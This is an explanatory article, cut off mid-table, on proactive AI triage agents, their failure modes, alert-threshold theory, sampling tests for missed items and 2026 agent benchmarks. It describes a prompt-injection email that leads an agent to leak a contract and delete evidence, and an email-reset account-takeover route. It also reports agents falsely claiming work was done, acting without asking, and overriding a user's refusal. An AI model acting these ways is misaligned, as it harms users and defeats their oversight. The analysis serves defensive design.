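# AI agents that triage information and prompt people: how they fail and what protects against it

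## What triage agents do and how they can fail

A triage agent is an AI agent that sorts incoming information for a person and decides what to raise, what to hold back and what to act on. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that can use tools, so it can open a mailbox, check a calendar or send a message as well as produce text. A triage agent reads the accounts its user has connected, which may include email, workplace chat, calendars, invoices and phone notifications. Most of what arrives needs no response. When something does, the agent can send an alert to tell the person that an item needs attention, or an approval request to ask them to allow or refuse an action it proposes.

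Spam filters and mail rules have sorted messages for decades using senders, keywords and statistical patterns, and people still look over what remains. A triage agent uses the meaning of messages, so it can connect a cancelled flight with a meeting in another city and draft the apology. It also decides what deserves attention, which people used to do by skimming the inbox, and a person who trusts the agent has little reason to keep checking. Like a spam filter, a bad agent can hide a message about a deadline. It can also misdescribe a message, send a private document to a stranger or delete something its user wanted.

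### Products in use in late 2026

Law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer kind of AI product that, unlike a chatbot, doesn't need a question to start working. It runs in the provider's cloud, checks the user's accounts through the day, remembers what it learns and usually asks before it sends a message or makes a payment. The firm's sample morning briefing flags a contract that came back with changes, a supplier's overdue invoice and a school pickup that clashes with a client call, and includes draft replies.

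OpenAI took an early step in this direction in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares a morning briefing from topics the user has recently discussed with the chatbot. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, promising help "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". OpenClaw became a craze in January 2026. People use it to install agents on their own computers, give them goals and leave them running. By May, PCWorld's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT are done waiting for your prompts* (2026) treated "proactive" AI as the next trend. Anthropic's Claude Tag, a workplace version, followed in June. Quartz (2026) described it as joining a company's Slack channels, monitoring them and flagging updates.

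The large companies released their personal agents close together in the months after that. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Meta's Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. OpenAI introduced its own agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. When a dot has no assigned task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the user's connected apps. In that mode it can read but cannot send messages, change anything or control a browser. Users set rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Since 28 October, dots have also been texting some American subscribers updates that may be relevant to them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*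 (2026).

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Duet sends a briefing each morning, checks the connected accounts every few hours and otherwise contacts the user only when something needs attention or approval. According to Inc. Russia, it doesn't check constantly because that would soon exhaust a subscriber's usage allowance. Google markets Gemini Spark as a round-the-clock personal agent, and xAI offers Grok Bot, which pauses and shows a card in the chat when an action needs the user's consent.

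Nearly all of this information comes from the companies, directly or through journalists, and it explains what the products are for much better than how well they judge. Anthropic presents judgement as Duet's main strength, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. The Indian Express reported at the launch that Anthropic also concedes Duet might misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent.

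### From a notification to a decision

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, published by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team in July 2026, describes the work in more detail. It covers a model that operates phones and computers through their screens. The team added a software layer that starts work from phone notifications, without waiting for an instruction. Other products surely differ in detail, but any triage agent has to do these jobs in some form.

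The software first collects notifications in short batches. The team chose notifications because they cover messages, travel, banking, deliveries and appointments on one device. Users can also grant or withhold access app by app, which is less intrusive than recording the screen or microphone. But notifications are "partial and noisy". Each app shows only what it was built to show, so the software treats a notification as a clue and looks up more information when necessary.

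Next it discards what it classifies as noise and turns the rest into structured events. Each event records the source, the people and things involved, the time, a first estimate of urgency and the actions open to the user. The software then adds the event to what the team calls an affair, an ongoing matter such as a trip, a purchase or a family arrangement, kept on file with its deadlines and unresolved tasks. In the team's running example, an airline sends a late-night notice that it has cancelled the user's flight the next morning. The notice alone suggests searching for another flight, but together with the trip, the hotel booking and the meeting the trip was for, it might suggest a train. The team does not dwell on the fact that the software removes noise before it consults the affairs, so it discards a notification that looks trivial by itself even when the context would have shown its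 importance.

The software now judges whether to step in. It works out what should happen next in each matter, what information is missing and how much time remains, and estimates its confidence in these conclusions. Then it weighs the urgency, the consequences, the strength of the evidence and the effort it could save the user. Depending on the result, it proposes a task at once, puts it on a to-do list for later, or suppresses it. Before interrupting the user, it may do low-risk preparation, such as looking up trains or checking whether a refund has arrived, so that it can offer options instead of a bare reminder. It waits for the user's confirmation before making payments or bookings or sending messages.

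The agents in these products can generally leave an item unreported, include it in a briefing, send an alert about it, ask the user to approve an action, or act alone. Alibaba's software also records whether the user approved, changed, rejected, ignored or completed each proposal, and adjusts its later proposals accordingly.

The team gives worked examples of how its notification software judges what matters, but the benchmarks it lists do not measure how often the software suppresses something important. The team reports that its model completed 92.2% of the tasks on MobileWorld-Real, its own collection of more than 400 tasks on real phones. That score measures how reliably the agent carries out a task it has already been given.

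### The failures and where they start

Each failure in the table usually starts at a particular step in this sequence, though an early mistake often becomes visible only at the end.

| Failure | Definition | Where it usually starts |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | An item needed attention and the agent did not raise it, or raised it too late | Collection, noise removal or the judgement of urgency |
| False alarm | The agent sent an alert about an item that did not need attention | The judgement of urgency |
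| Misprioritisation | The agent raised an item in the wrong order or with the wrong urgency | Linking the item to its context, or the judgement of urgency |
| False report | The agent told the person something untrue about an item or about its own work | Extracting the event, or reporting after an action |
| Leak | Information reached a person, channel or service that should not have it | Preparing or sending something |
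| Unauthorised action | The agent did something that the person had not allowed | The choice between asking and acting |

The Alibaba team found tendencies in its own model that could cause two of these failures. The model sometimes reported success after preparing a result but before taking the last step, such as sending the message or submitting the form, which in a triage agent would be a false report. The model also tended to neglect rare but critical actions, including asking the user a question, and to fall back on ordinary clicks. A triage agent with that tendency would act when it should have asked. The team was studying how the model operates apps, and it trained the model against both tendencies, so this is evidence that the failures can happen but doesn't show how often they happen in an inbox.

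Leaks and unauthorised actions can also result from prompt injection, in which someone places text in a message, page or file and an agent reads it as an instruction. A language model receives both its user's orders and a stranger's email as text, so it can mistake one for the other.

### One inbox over a day

Joan Petrie, an invented user, runs a small surveying firm. Her triage agent sends her a briefing at 7 a.m. and then checks her accounts every three hours.

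A client's lawyer returns a contract with changes overnight, and the client's offer lapses at five that afternoon. The deadline is in the attachment, but the covering note asks Petrie to reply at her convenience, and the agent lists the contract eighth in her briefing, under matters for later in the week. This is a misprioritisation, because Petrie has the information but its position makes her unlikely to act on it in time.

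At twenty past seven, Petrie's son's school sends its weekly bulletin. In the third paragraph, the school announces that its boiler has failed and it will close at noon. Petrie has ignored almost every bulletin since September, and at the ten o'clock check the agent discards this one as confidently as the others. This is a miss, and Petrie learns of the closure only when the school rings at a quarter past twelve.

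At the ten o'clock check, the agent also finds a trade newsletter with the subject line "Final notice: your access ends today". It sends an alert, and Petrie steps out of a site meeting to read an offer for a subscription she has never had. She loses four minutes to this false alarm and will be a little less patient with the next alert.

At two Petrie reaches the contract, reads it with some horror and approves the agent's draft reply accepting the changes. The agent pastes the text into a reply but doesn't send it, then tells her that the lawyer has her acceptance. Because of this false report she does nothing more, and at five the reply is still in the drafts folder.

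A stranger's email arrives in time for the four o'clock check. It reads like an enquiry about a survey, except for two lines at the bottom that ask the agent to send the latest client contract to an outside address "for a conflict check" and then delete the enquiry. The agent does both, which leaks the contract and deletes an email without authorisation. Agents can take unauthorised actions without an attacker, as OpenClaw did when it deleted messages from a real user's inbox. A leak can also be authorised, as this one would have been if the agent had asked Petrie about forwarding the contract and she had tapped yes without reading.

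### Why a miss is the hardest failure to notice

Petrie recognised the false alarm as soon as she opened the newsletter. She will learn about the unsent acceptance when the lawyer or the client complains. The leak is more worrying because the agent deleted the message that caused it, but the sent folder still has a copy of the reply, with an address and a time. She discovered the miss only because the school telephoned. If the third paragraph had offered ten places on a trip to the first parents who replied, she might never have found out.

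Suppose 200 items reached her that day, and the agent raised twelve, nine of which needed her attention, and set aside the other 188. The agent's precision, the share of its alerts that needed attention, is nine out of twelve, or 75%, and she can calculate it from the alerts on her phone. To calculate its recall, the share of the items needing attention that it raised, she would also have to know how many of the 188 needed attention. She would have to read them to find out, which is the work she uses the agent to avoid.

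A record of the agent's decisions is of limited help in finding items it wrongly dropped, because the entry for the school bulletin looks like the entries for items it was right to drop. Learning from the user's responses has the same weakness. In a design like Alibaba's, the software notes when Petrie rejects a bad proposal, but she cannot respond to a proposal that never reached her. Unless something else corrects for this, such feedback will tend to make an agent propose less and therefore miss more.

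An agent may also stay silent for reasons other than bad judgement, and the user can't tell this silence from a morning when nothing needed attention. The school may use an app that Petrie never connected. The message may have come just after a check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* lists updates missed between checks among Duet's limitations. Or the service may be down, as dots briefly were on 11 November 2026, according to notices collected in Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026).

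### Fowler's early warning

Martin Fowler, a software developer known for his books on programming, set out the case for and against such agents in his essay *Agentic Email* (17 February 2026). He had heard of people letting a model read all their mail, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval and send others by itself. He understood why, calling email "a vexing toad squatting on my life" and adding that chat tools have increased the load.

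Fowler's objection is about security. He cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, sensitive information and external communication. An agent with only two of these is much safer because, for example, it has no secrets to leak or no way to send them out. An email agent has all three, since anyone with the address can write to it, the archive is full of private matters and the agent can reply. Fowler adds that many services reset passwords by email. An attacker who gets the agent to forward a reset message and delete the original could take over the user's other accounts.

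Fowler also describes a remedy that an acquaintance uses. The agent can read the mail but has no internet connection, and it writes draft replies for a person to review in a plain text file, where nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. This setup prevents the agent from communicating externally. Fowler accepts that it is far less capable than a full email agent and thinks safety may require that.

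When he wrote, he knew of no major breach through agentic email, and he allowed that he might be alarmist. His argument rests on how the systems work, not on a record of harm, but it is still a good one because each part of the trifecta is plainly true of email. OpenAI has similarly advised users of its earlier ChatGPT agent to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", which is close to what a triage agent is asked to do.

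Fowler's essay is less useful on the other failures. It mentions that the agent decides which emails to ignore but doesn't elaborate. Confining the agent would have kept Petrie's contract from the stranger, but the agent would still have dropped the school bulletin.

### The main safeguards

With human confirmation, the agent shows a proposed action to a person, who allows or refuses it before anything happens. This works only if the person reads the request, which is less likely under approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve too many actions. Anthropic, which built human confirmation and several other protections into Duet, calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

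A scoped permission limits the agent to specific data, actions, recipients or times. Fowler's box is a strict example, and a milder one would let Petrie's agent write only to people already in her address book.

Automatic checks are separate programs that examine an action before the agent carries it out. Grok Bot's check considers what the user has asked for and, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, does not count text from an email or a web page as the user's request. A check that applied this rule correctly would have stopped the agent from following the stranger's instruction.

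An audit log records what the agent read, decided and did, and is kept where the agent cannot alter it. The log doesn't prevent failures by itself, but Petrie could use it to compare the agent's claim about her acceptance with what the mail server did.

An elusion test estimates how many important items the agent missed by having someone read a random sample of the items it set aside. If Petrie read 40 of the 188 items the agent set aside and found one that mattered, she could estimate that the 188 contained about five such items, and that the agent had raised roughly two thirds of what she needed to see. One find in 40 is weak evidence, and on many days the sample would contain none, so she would have to repeat the test for some weeks before she trusted the estimate.

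## The theory of alerts, misses and limited attention

A triage agent can rarely be certain that a message matters. At best it has a probability, and it has to turn that into a choice between interrupting someone and staying quiet. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that an item needs attention, C_i the cost of a needless interruption and C_m the cost of a miss. An alert turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_i. The expected cost of silence is p × C_m. The alert is the cheaper choice whenever

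p > C_i / (C_i + C_m)

Suppose a miss harms Joan Petrie fifty times as much as the lost time and annoyance of a needless alert. The threshold for alerting her is then a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that a message matters. The agent should interrupt her even about a message that is almost 98% likely to be nothing, because fifty needless interruptions harm her only as much as one miss.

This version of the rule penalizes an interruption only when the item turns out not to matter. If Petrie resents every interruption equally, the threshold becomes C_i / C_m, which is 2% instead of 1.96%. The difference is trivial as long as misses are far worse than interruptions.

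### Horvitz's early work

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, brought this reasoning to office software in the late 1990s. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues' *The Lumiere Project* (1998) used probability and utility to work out what help a software user needed. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) then derived the general threshold. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the software acts and whether the user wanted it to, and found the probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected value. The rule above is the special case in which both correct outcomes have a value of zero. Mutlu's slides for a 2026 university course still call the paper the "foundational framework" for proactive systems.

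Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read the user's open email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could either fill in a calendar entry or ask first. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability is in the middle of the range. The single threshold therefore becomes two, one for asking and one for acting.

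Suppose Petrie's agent can send replies without her approval. An unwanted reply does 20 units of harm, failing to send a wanted one does 10, and reading an approval request does 1. The agent should do nothing if the probability that she wants the reply is below 10%, ask between 10% and 95%, and send it without asking above 95%. If reading a request did 7 units of harm, asking would never be the best choice. Approval fatigue would raise the harm of each request toward that level. It would also make her answers less reliable, which this calculation leaves out.

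*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) treats the harm of not alerting as the harm of delay. Each message has some probability of belonging to a more or less critical class, and each class has a rate at which losses build up until the user reads the message. The value of an alert is the losses it prevents between now and when the user would have looked anyway. The software sends the alert if this value exceeds the expected harm of interrupting, averaged over what the user might be doing, such as writing, travelling or sitting in a meeting. It infers the user's likely activity from their calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and the sound in the room.

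Suppose there is a 20% chance that Petrie loses one unit for every minute a message goes unread, and an 80% chance that she loses nothing. Her expected loss is 0.2 units a minute. An alert now saves her an expected 12 units if she would otherwise check her mail in an hour, but only 1 if she would check in five minutes. If the interruption causes a loss of 5 units, the alert is worthwhile only in the first case.

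The model assumes that people check their mail sooner or later. Someone who relies on a triage agent may stop checking, and the hour in this example could become a week. Not alerting people therefore does more harm as they trust the agent more, so an agent that started with sensible thresholds would have to lower them.

The same framework supports the morning briefing, because several messages can share one interruption. Items that don't justify separate alerts may together justify one. Horvitz and his co-authors cautioned that adding up the messages' values overstates the benefit when the messages concern the same matter. Horvitz later worked on personalised estimates of the cost of interruption in the BusyBody project. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, lists this work.

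Their evidence was weaker than their theory. They trained an email classifier on about 1,500 messages and tested it on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages that a user had picked from a large inbox. In a separate check, one author scored 200 of his own messages, and his scores correlated at 0.9 with the software's. This is decent evidence that software could tell urgent mail from ordinary mail even then. But half of the messages in the main test were high priority, a much larger share than in almost any real inbox.

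### What happens when urgent messages are rare

Suppose Petrie receives 200 messages a day, four of them urgent. Her agent alerts her to 95% of the urgent messages (its recall) and 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate). On an average day it raises 3.8 urgent messages and 9.8 non-urgent ones, so only 28% of its alerts concern something urgent. Over 30 days it also misses six of the 120 urgent messages.

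The same agent, with the same error rates, would have a precision of 95% on a test set of 250 urgent and 250 ordinary messages. Its precision is lower for Petrie because she gets 49 ordinary messages for every urgent one, so most of her alerts are false even though the agent wrongly flags only a small share of the ordinary messages.

The next table shows what happens when a designer changes only the threshold. It makes the textbook simplification that the agent's scores for urgent and ordinary messages form two bell curves of equal width. The last column applies a penalty of 1 for each false alert and 50 for each miss.

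| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Misses in 30 days | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.7% | 3.2 | 1.4 | 69% | 24 | 41 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 3.6 | 4.4 | 45% | 12 | 24 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28% | 6 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8% | 4.0 | 32.9 | 11% | 1.2 | 35 |

The agent with 95% recall has the lowest total cost of the four, and it is very close to the best possible setting for these costs. At that setting, the agent sends alerts for messages with as little as about a 2% chance of being urgent, as the rule requires. Precision is much higher than 2% because most alerts concern messages well above that threshold. Raising recall to 99% would prevent about five misses a month, but Petrie would get about 144 extra false alerts for each miss prevented.

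Petrie notices the ten false alerts a day in this table, but not the misses. She could reasonably complain about the false alerts, since hospital staff also learn to ignore alerts that are mostly wrong. If the designer responds by moving to the 80% setting, her alerts become far more accurate, but the misses quadruple. She would probably call that an improvement because she doesn't see the misses.

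The rule also requires p to be a true probability. A classifier trained on equal numbers of urgent and ordinary messages may assign a 50% probability to a message in Petrie's inbox that has only a 2% chance of being urgent. If the designer applied the 2% threshold to these uncorrected figures, the agent in the example would send more than 60 false alerts a day.

Adam Wiggins, a developer, ran into several of these problems when he built a classifier for his own email. He labelled a few hundred messages as "priority", "fyi" or "ignore", and had to dig older priority messages out of his archive because they made up less than 10% of recent mail. He trained the classifier on three quarters of the messages and tested it on the other 90. When its confidence was high, it was right 93% of the time. But of the 11 priority messages in the test, it labelled five correctly and one incorrectly, and its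 confidence was too low to label the other five. For priority messages, that is a precision of 100% and a recall of 45%. Wiggins would set the uncertain messages aside for review so that they weren't lost, but someone would still have to read them.

One failure in Wiggins's test shows the limits of moving a threshold. The classifier gave a payment receipt for a passport renewal an 18% chance of being a priority. Wiggins needed to print the receipt for his application, and under the 2% rule an 18% chance easily justifies an alert. But the classifier gave a 19% chance to a photography studio's customer survey, which he wanted to ignore, so any threshold low enough to catch the receipt would also let the survey through. The test covered one man's inbox with 11 priority messages, so the percentages would change considerably in a second test.

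### Alert limits and changing costs

Many people would find it easier to allow an agent five alerts a day than to choose a probability threshold for alerts. The agent then has to rank messages instead of classifying each one separately, so whether it raises a message depends on what else arrived that day.

Suppose urgent messages arrive independently, at an average of four a day. More than five would arrive on about one day in five. With a limit of five alerts a day, even an agent that ranked every message perfectly would leave out about 12 urgent messages in 30 days, twice as many as the imperfect agent misses with no limit. On quiet days, it would send false alarms if it used all five alerts. Petrie would get five alerts a day instead of nearly fourteen, which might well be worth the extra misses to her, but a better model would not remove those misses because they come from the limit.

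A ranking should also use expected loss, not probability alone. A message with a 5% chance of losing Petrie 1,000 units belongs above one that will certainly lose her 10. Ranking needs only the right order, so it can still work when the probabilities are all too high or all too low. Live alerts are harder to rank because at ten in the morning the agent doesn't know what will arrive in the afternoon. A briefing avoids this by ranking messages that have already arrived, but Petrie sees them later.

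Interruptions also do more harm at some times than at others. Between jobs, an interruption might do Petrie a fifth of a unit of harm, and her threshold would be 0.4%. In front of a client, it might do ten units, and the threshold would be about 17%. No single threshold suits both situations, because a message with a 5% chance of being urgent should trigger an alert between jobs but wait during a client meeting. Horvitz similarly argued that LookOut's threshold should rise when the user is concentrating deeply on another task and can fall when the user is in a hurry, because a hurried user loses more when help doesn't appear.

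The harm a miss does differs between people and changes over time. Wiggins notes that a recruiter's message may be a priority for someone looking for work but irrelevant to someone who has just started a job. He also quotes Gmail's Priority Inbox team, which wrote in 2010 that ranking importance is harder than detecting spam because users disagree about what is important.

One objection is that nobody knows these costs. Petrie can't say how many newsletters equal one school closure, and Horvitz and his colleagues were still looking for good ways to assess the cost of interruptions. In practice, designers pick a threshold that seems to work, but as Horvitz pointed out, that threshold still implies a view of the costs. Wiggins had his classifier assign a label only when the probability was at least 50%, a figure he says he picked arbitrarily. Applied to alerts, that threshold would treat a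 miss as no worse than a needless interruption, and few people would agree with that.

### How learning from clicks hides misses

An agent might learn what matters from its user's behaviour. LookOut did this by tracking how people handled their mail. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program saved the message as relevant to scheduling. It could learn this way even from messages where it had failed to offer help, because the user still read them.

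When a triage agent hides messages it considers unimportant, the user's reactions can't correct it for underestimating their urgency. Suppose Petrie's agent alerts her to messages it thinks have more than a 2% chance of being urgent. It estimates the chance at 5% for trade newsletters, when the truth is 0.1%, and at 1% for school bulletins, when the truth is 4%. Petrie dismisses the newsletter alerts, and that estimate falls until the alerts stop. But the agent never shows her the bulletins, so she can't react to them, and that estimate stays at 1% however long she uses the agent. Meanwhile she dismisses fewer alerts each month, so a company that judged the agent by its dismissal rate would see steady progress even though the agent was still hiding urgent bulletins.

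Wiggins is considering letting users report a false priority by dismissing the notification, which would have the same gap. He also suggests learning from the mailbox's history of replies and read messages. This is better because it includes messages that people found for themselves, but it would work less well once they relied on the agent to find messages.

The agent can close the gap by showing the user some of the messages it would otherwise set aside. If it chooses them at random, it can also use the user's answers to estimate how much it misses.

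### The elusion test

Lawyers have used this kind of estimate for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. Software ranks or classifies the documents, and people never read most of the ones it sets aside. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

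Software can miss a large share of the relevant documents even when only a small share of those it rejects are relevant. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of them are relevant. Only 5% of the 900,000 it rejects are relevant, but that is 45,000 documents, so its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, is just 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

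In 30 days Petrie's agent handles 6,000 messages and sets aside about 5,600. Suppose she reads ten of these at random each day, 300 in all, and finds nothing urgent. If the miss rate (the share of set-aside messages that are urgent) were e, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − e)^300, which is 5% when e is about 1%. She can therefore rule out a miss rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but she can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 56 missed messages.

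Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that this absence doesn't mean the drug has no side effects.

Petrie's agent raised 114 urgent messages that month. If it missed six others, its recall was 95%, and if it missed 56, its recall was 67%. Her clean sample is consistent with both. With six misses among the 5,600 messages, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 72% of the time. To rule out six or more misses at 95% confidence, she would have to read about 2,200 of the messages and find nothing urgent, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent.

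Legal practice has often obscured how weak these estimates are. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), lawyers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In Petrie's pile, two percentage points is 112 messages, almost as many as all the urgent ones she received. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" the accuracy of such sampling, partly by implying that the same margin applies to recall. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall to within five points requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample, not 385 documents in total. Because 2% of Petrie's messages are urgent, she would have to read about 96 days of mail, including everything the agent raised, to find that many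 urgent ones.

Repeating the test until it gives a good result makes it less reliable. Lewis and colleagues prove that when a legal review stops the first time its estimated recall reaches the target, the true recall is, on average, lower than the estimate. An agent with a 1% miss rate has only about a 5% chance of passing Petrie's test in a given month, but a 46% chance of passing at least once in twelve monthly tests. Petrie should therefore decide beforehand how many samples to read and count all of them.

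### Sampling the wrong pile

An elusion test can also fail because it samples only the set-aside documents, and the missed items may be elsewhere. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two ways of reviewing about 45,000 documents from a public archive. In one, 24 people read documents that the software selected, and the software learned from their decisions. Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a sample of the set-aside documents put this review's recall at 100%, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software learned from these wrong decisions, but the test did not examine those documents.

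*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) studied document reviews in Irish litigation. In five instances from that study, elusion sampling also overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. The ACEDS article's writer advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but courts in two large American cases have refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

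Petrie should therefore sample from everything that reached her accounts, not from the agent's list of what it set aside. If an agent removed noise first, as Alibaba's notification software does, and listed only items that remained, a sample from the list would leave out the items removed as noise, and many misses begin at that step. The sample would also leave out any alert that Petrie swiped away by mistake.

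The person reading the sample can be wrong too. In the Redgrave study, one expert read 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. After seeing the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed his mind on ten of them. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without knowing how the software classified it. For Petrie, that would mean adding some messages the agent had raised to the sample and hiding its explanations until she had decided.

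Petrie has an advantage over the lawyers because she is the authority on what matters to her. But lawyers usually test a fixed collection, while her mail keeps changing, and by the time she reads a sampled message, its deadline may have passed. Even if she read every sampled message in time, a sample of 300 would catch only about one missed message in twenty.

### Checking for rare and costly misses

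Random sampling is a reasonable way to detect an agent that misses messages often, but a poor way to establish that an agent will not make one ruinous mistake. If 5% of the messages Petrie's agent set aside had been misses, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly have included at least one. But if a miss that could ruin her business occurs once in 10,000 set-aside messages, she would need to check about 30,000 and find no such miss to put an upper limit on the rate at 1 in 10,000. At ten a day, this would take more than eight years. Wiggins expects his own needs to change within six to twelve months, and the company would surely replace the model well before she finished.

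She could look where misses are more likely. In the bell-curve example, the highest-scoring 22% of set-aside messages contain about 92% of the misses, so sampling from those would find misses roughly four times as fast. This helps with messages the agent was unsure about, but not with an urgent message it scored close to zero, so some of the sample should still come from the bottom of the pile.

Petrie would do better with a fixed rule, outside the agent's control, for the few senders whose messages she must not miss. The rule would forward everything from the school and the client's lawyer. She would get a few needless alerts a week, but she could rely on the rule without estimating the agent's recall.

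## Simulated tests of when agents speak up or stay silent

An alert threshold is only useful if the agent can tell which situations need attention. In 2026 several research groups built benchmarks, or fixed sets of scored tasks, to compare models on this skill. Older agent benchmarks mostly give the agent an instruction and check whether it carries it out. In the newer ones, the agent has to notice for itself when something needs doing, and often it should do nothing.

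### KnowU-Bench and the user's habits

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) tests 11 models as agents operating a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. Of its 192 tasks, 42 give clear instructions and 86 give vague ones that depend on the user's preferences, such as "order me lunch". The other 64 are proactive tasks, which don't specify a job. The agent receives the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour, and must act, ask first or stay silent.

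The four invented users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each proactive situation appears once for each user, because the right response depends on the person. The researcher switches off his 7:30 alarm on Friday nights, so an agent that does this for him is helping, but the same action could make someone else late for a Saturday shift. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user from a written profile that the agent can't see, and accepts or refuses what the agent proposes. Software then checks what happened on the phone, including whether the agent carried on after a refusal.

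Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score. With clear instructions, it completed 94% of the easier tasks and 71% of the harder ones. On the proactive tasks, it completed 84% of the easier ones and 53% of the harder. Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading models can usually operate a phone, and that their main weakness is judging what to do for whom, and when.

An agent can score well on the proactive tasks without good judgement, though. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, intervened in only 32% of the cases that called for it, yet passed about 63% of the proactive tasks. Most of its passes must therefore have come from staying silent or backing off. Chen and colleagues don't report the score of an agent that never acts, which would show how many of these passes required any judgement.

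### Four ways to get it wrong

Chen and colleagues also sorted Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand. The model failed about 20 of the 64 proactive tasks, so the percentages below represent roughly 12, 4, 3 and 1 failures.

In 60% of the failures, the agent intervened unnecessarily. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent decided that the user wanted to buy something, though nothing on the phone or in the log suggested this. It opened a shopping app and browsed to the user's account page without asking. A triage agent with this fault would send false alarms, or take unauthorised actions if it could act alone.

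In 20%, the agent failed to step in. For example, the grandmother usually opens her browser at home in the morning to check the weather in Beijing. At 8:10 a.m. the agent had the evidence it needed but did nothing, though this miss was harmless.

In 15%, the agent chose the right moment but couldn't finish the job. One agent worked out that its user clears out screenshots on Tuesday afternoons and keeps those from the past 30 days. It opened the gallery, got lost among previews and pop-ups, and deleted none of the old ones. If a triage agent then told its user that the job was done, it would also be reporting falsely.

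The remaining 5% is a single case in which the agent persisted after a refusal. In Chen and colleagues' example, a text message arrived that read "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked the developer whether it should act, and he refused. It then decided that the message was spam and blocked the number. One case is too few to show how often this happens, but it is the most worrying of the four because the agent asked for confirmation as intended and then ignored the answer. Blocking the number would also cause later misses, since Bob's messages would no longer get through.

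Needless interventions outnumbered failures to step in by three to one, but this ratio might not hold for an agent triaging an inbox. It depends on how many of the tasks called for silence, and it comes from only about 20 errors by one model. The agent is also told to review the situation and decide whether there is a task to perform, which may encourage it to find one.

The bigger difference from triage is that KnowU-Bench mostly rewards agents for following the user's habits, while messages that need attention often break a routine. Joan Petrie had ignored nearly every school bulletin since September, so an agent that had learned her habits well would have ignored the one about the boiler too.

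On tasks with vague instructions, two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from not asking the user enough. In one example, the user wanted to remove the clothes they disliked from a shopping cart. The log had too little evidence of the user's taste, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking. Asking more questions isn't enough by itself, since ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Sonnet 4.6 and did worse.

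### Simulated users who answer back

A fixed log can't show how a person would respond to an interruption, so Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, had a simulated user and an assistant take turns on the same simulated phone. Their benchmark, PARE, has 143 scenarios involving email, messages, calendars, shopping and similar apps. A language model drafted the scenarios and the researchers checked each one. In the paper's example, the user has a half-finished shopping list and gets a text from a roommate saying they are out of soap. The assistant should connect the two without being asked.

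GPT-5-mini simulates the user, who must open apps and move between screens as a person would, and sees only the beginning of each notification. The assistant gets the full text and can search every app. While it observes, it can only read, wait or propose something. If the user accepts a proposal, the assistant can then act in all the apps. Each scenario lasts at most ten turns.

Nathani and colleagues ran seven models four times on each scenario. They measured how often the assistant achieved the user's goal, how often it made a proposal, and how many proposals the user accepted.

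| Model | Goals achieved | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios passed in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 16.1% |
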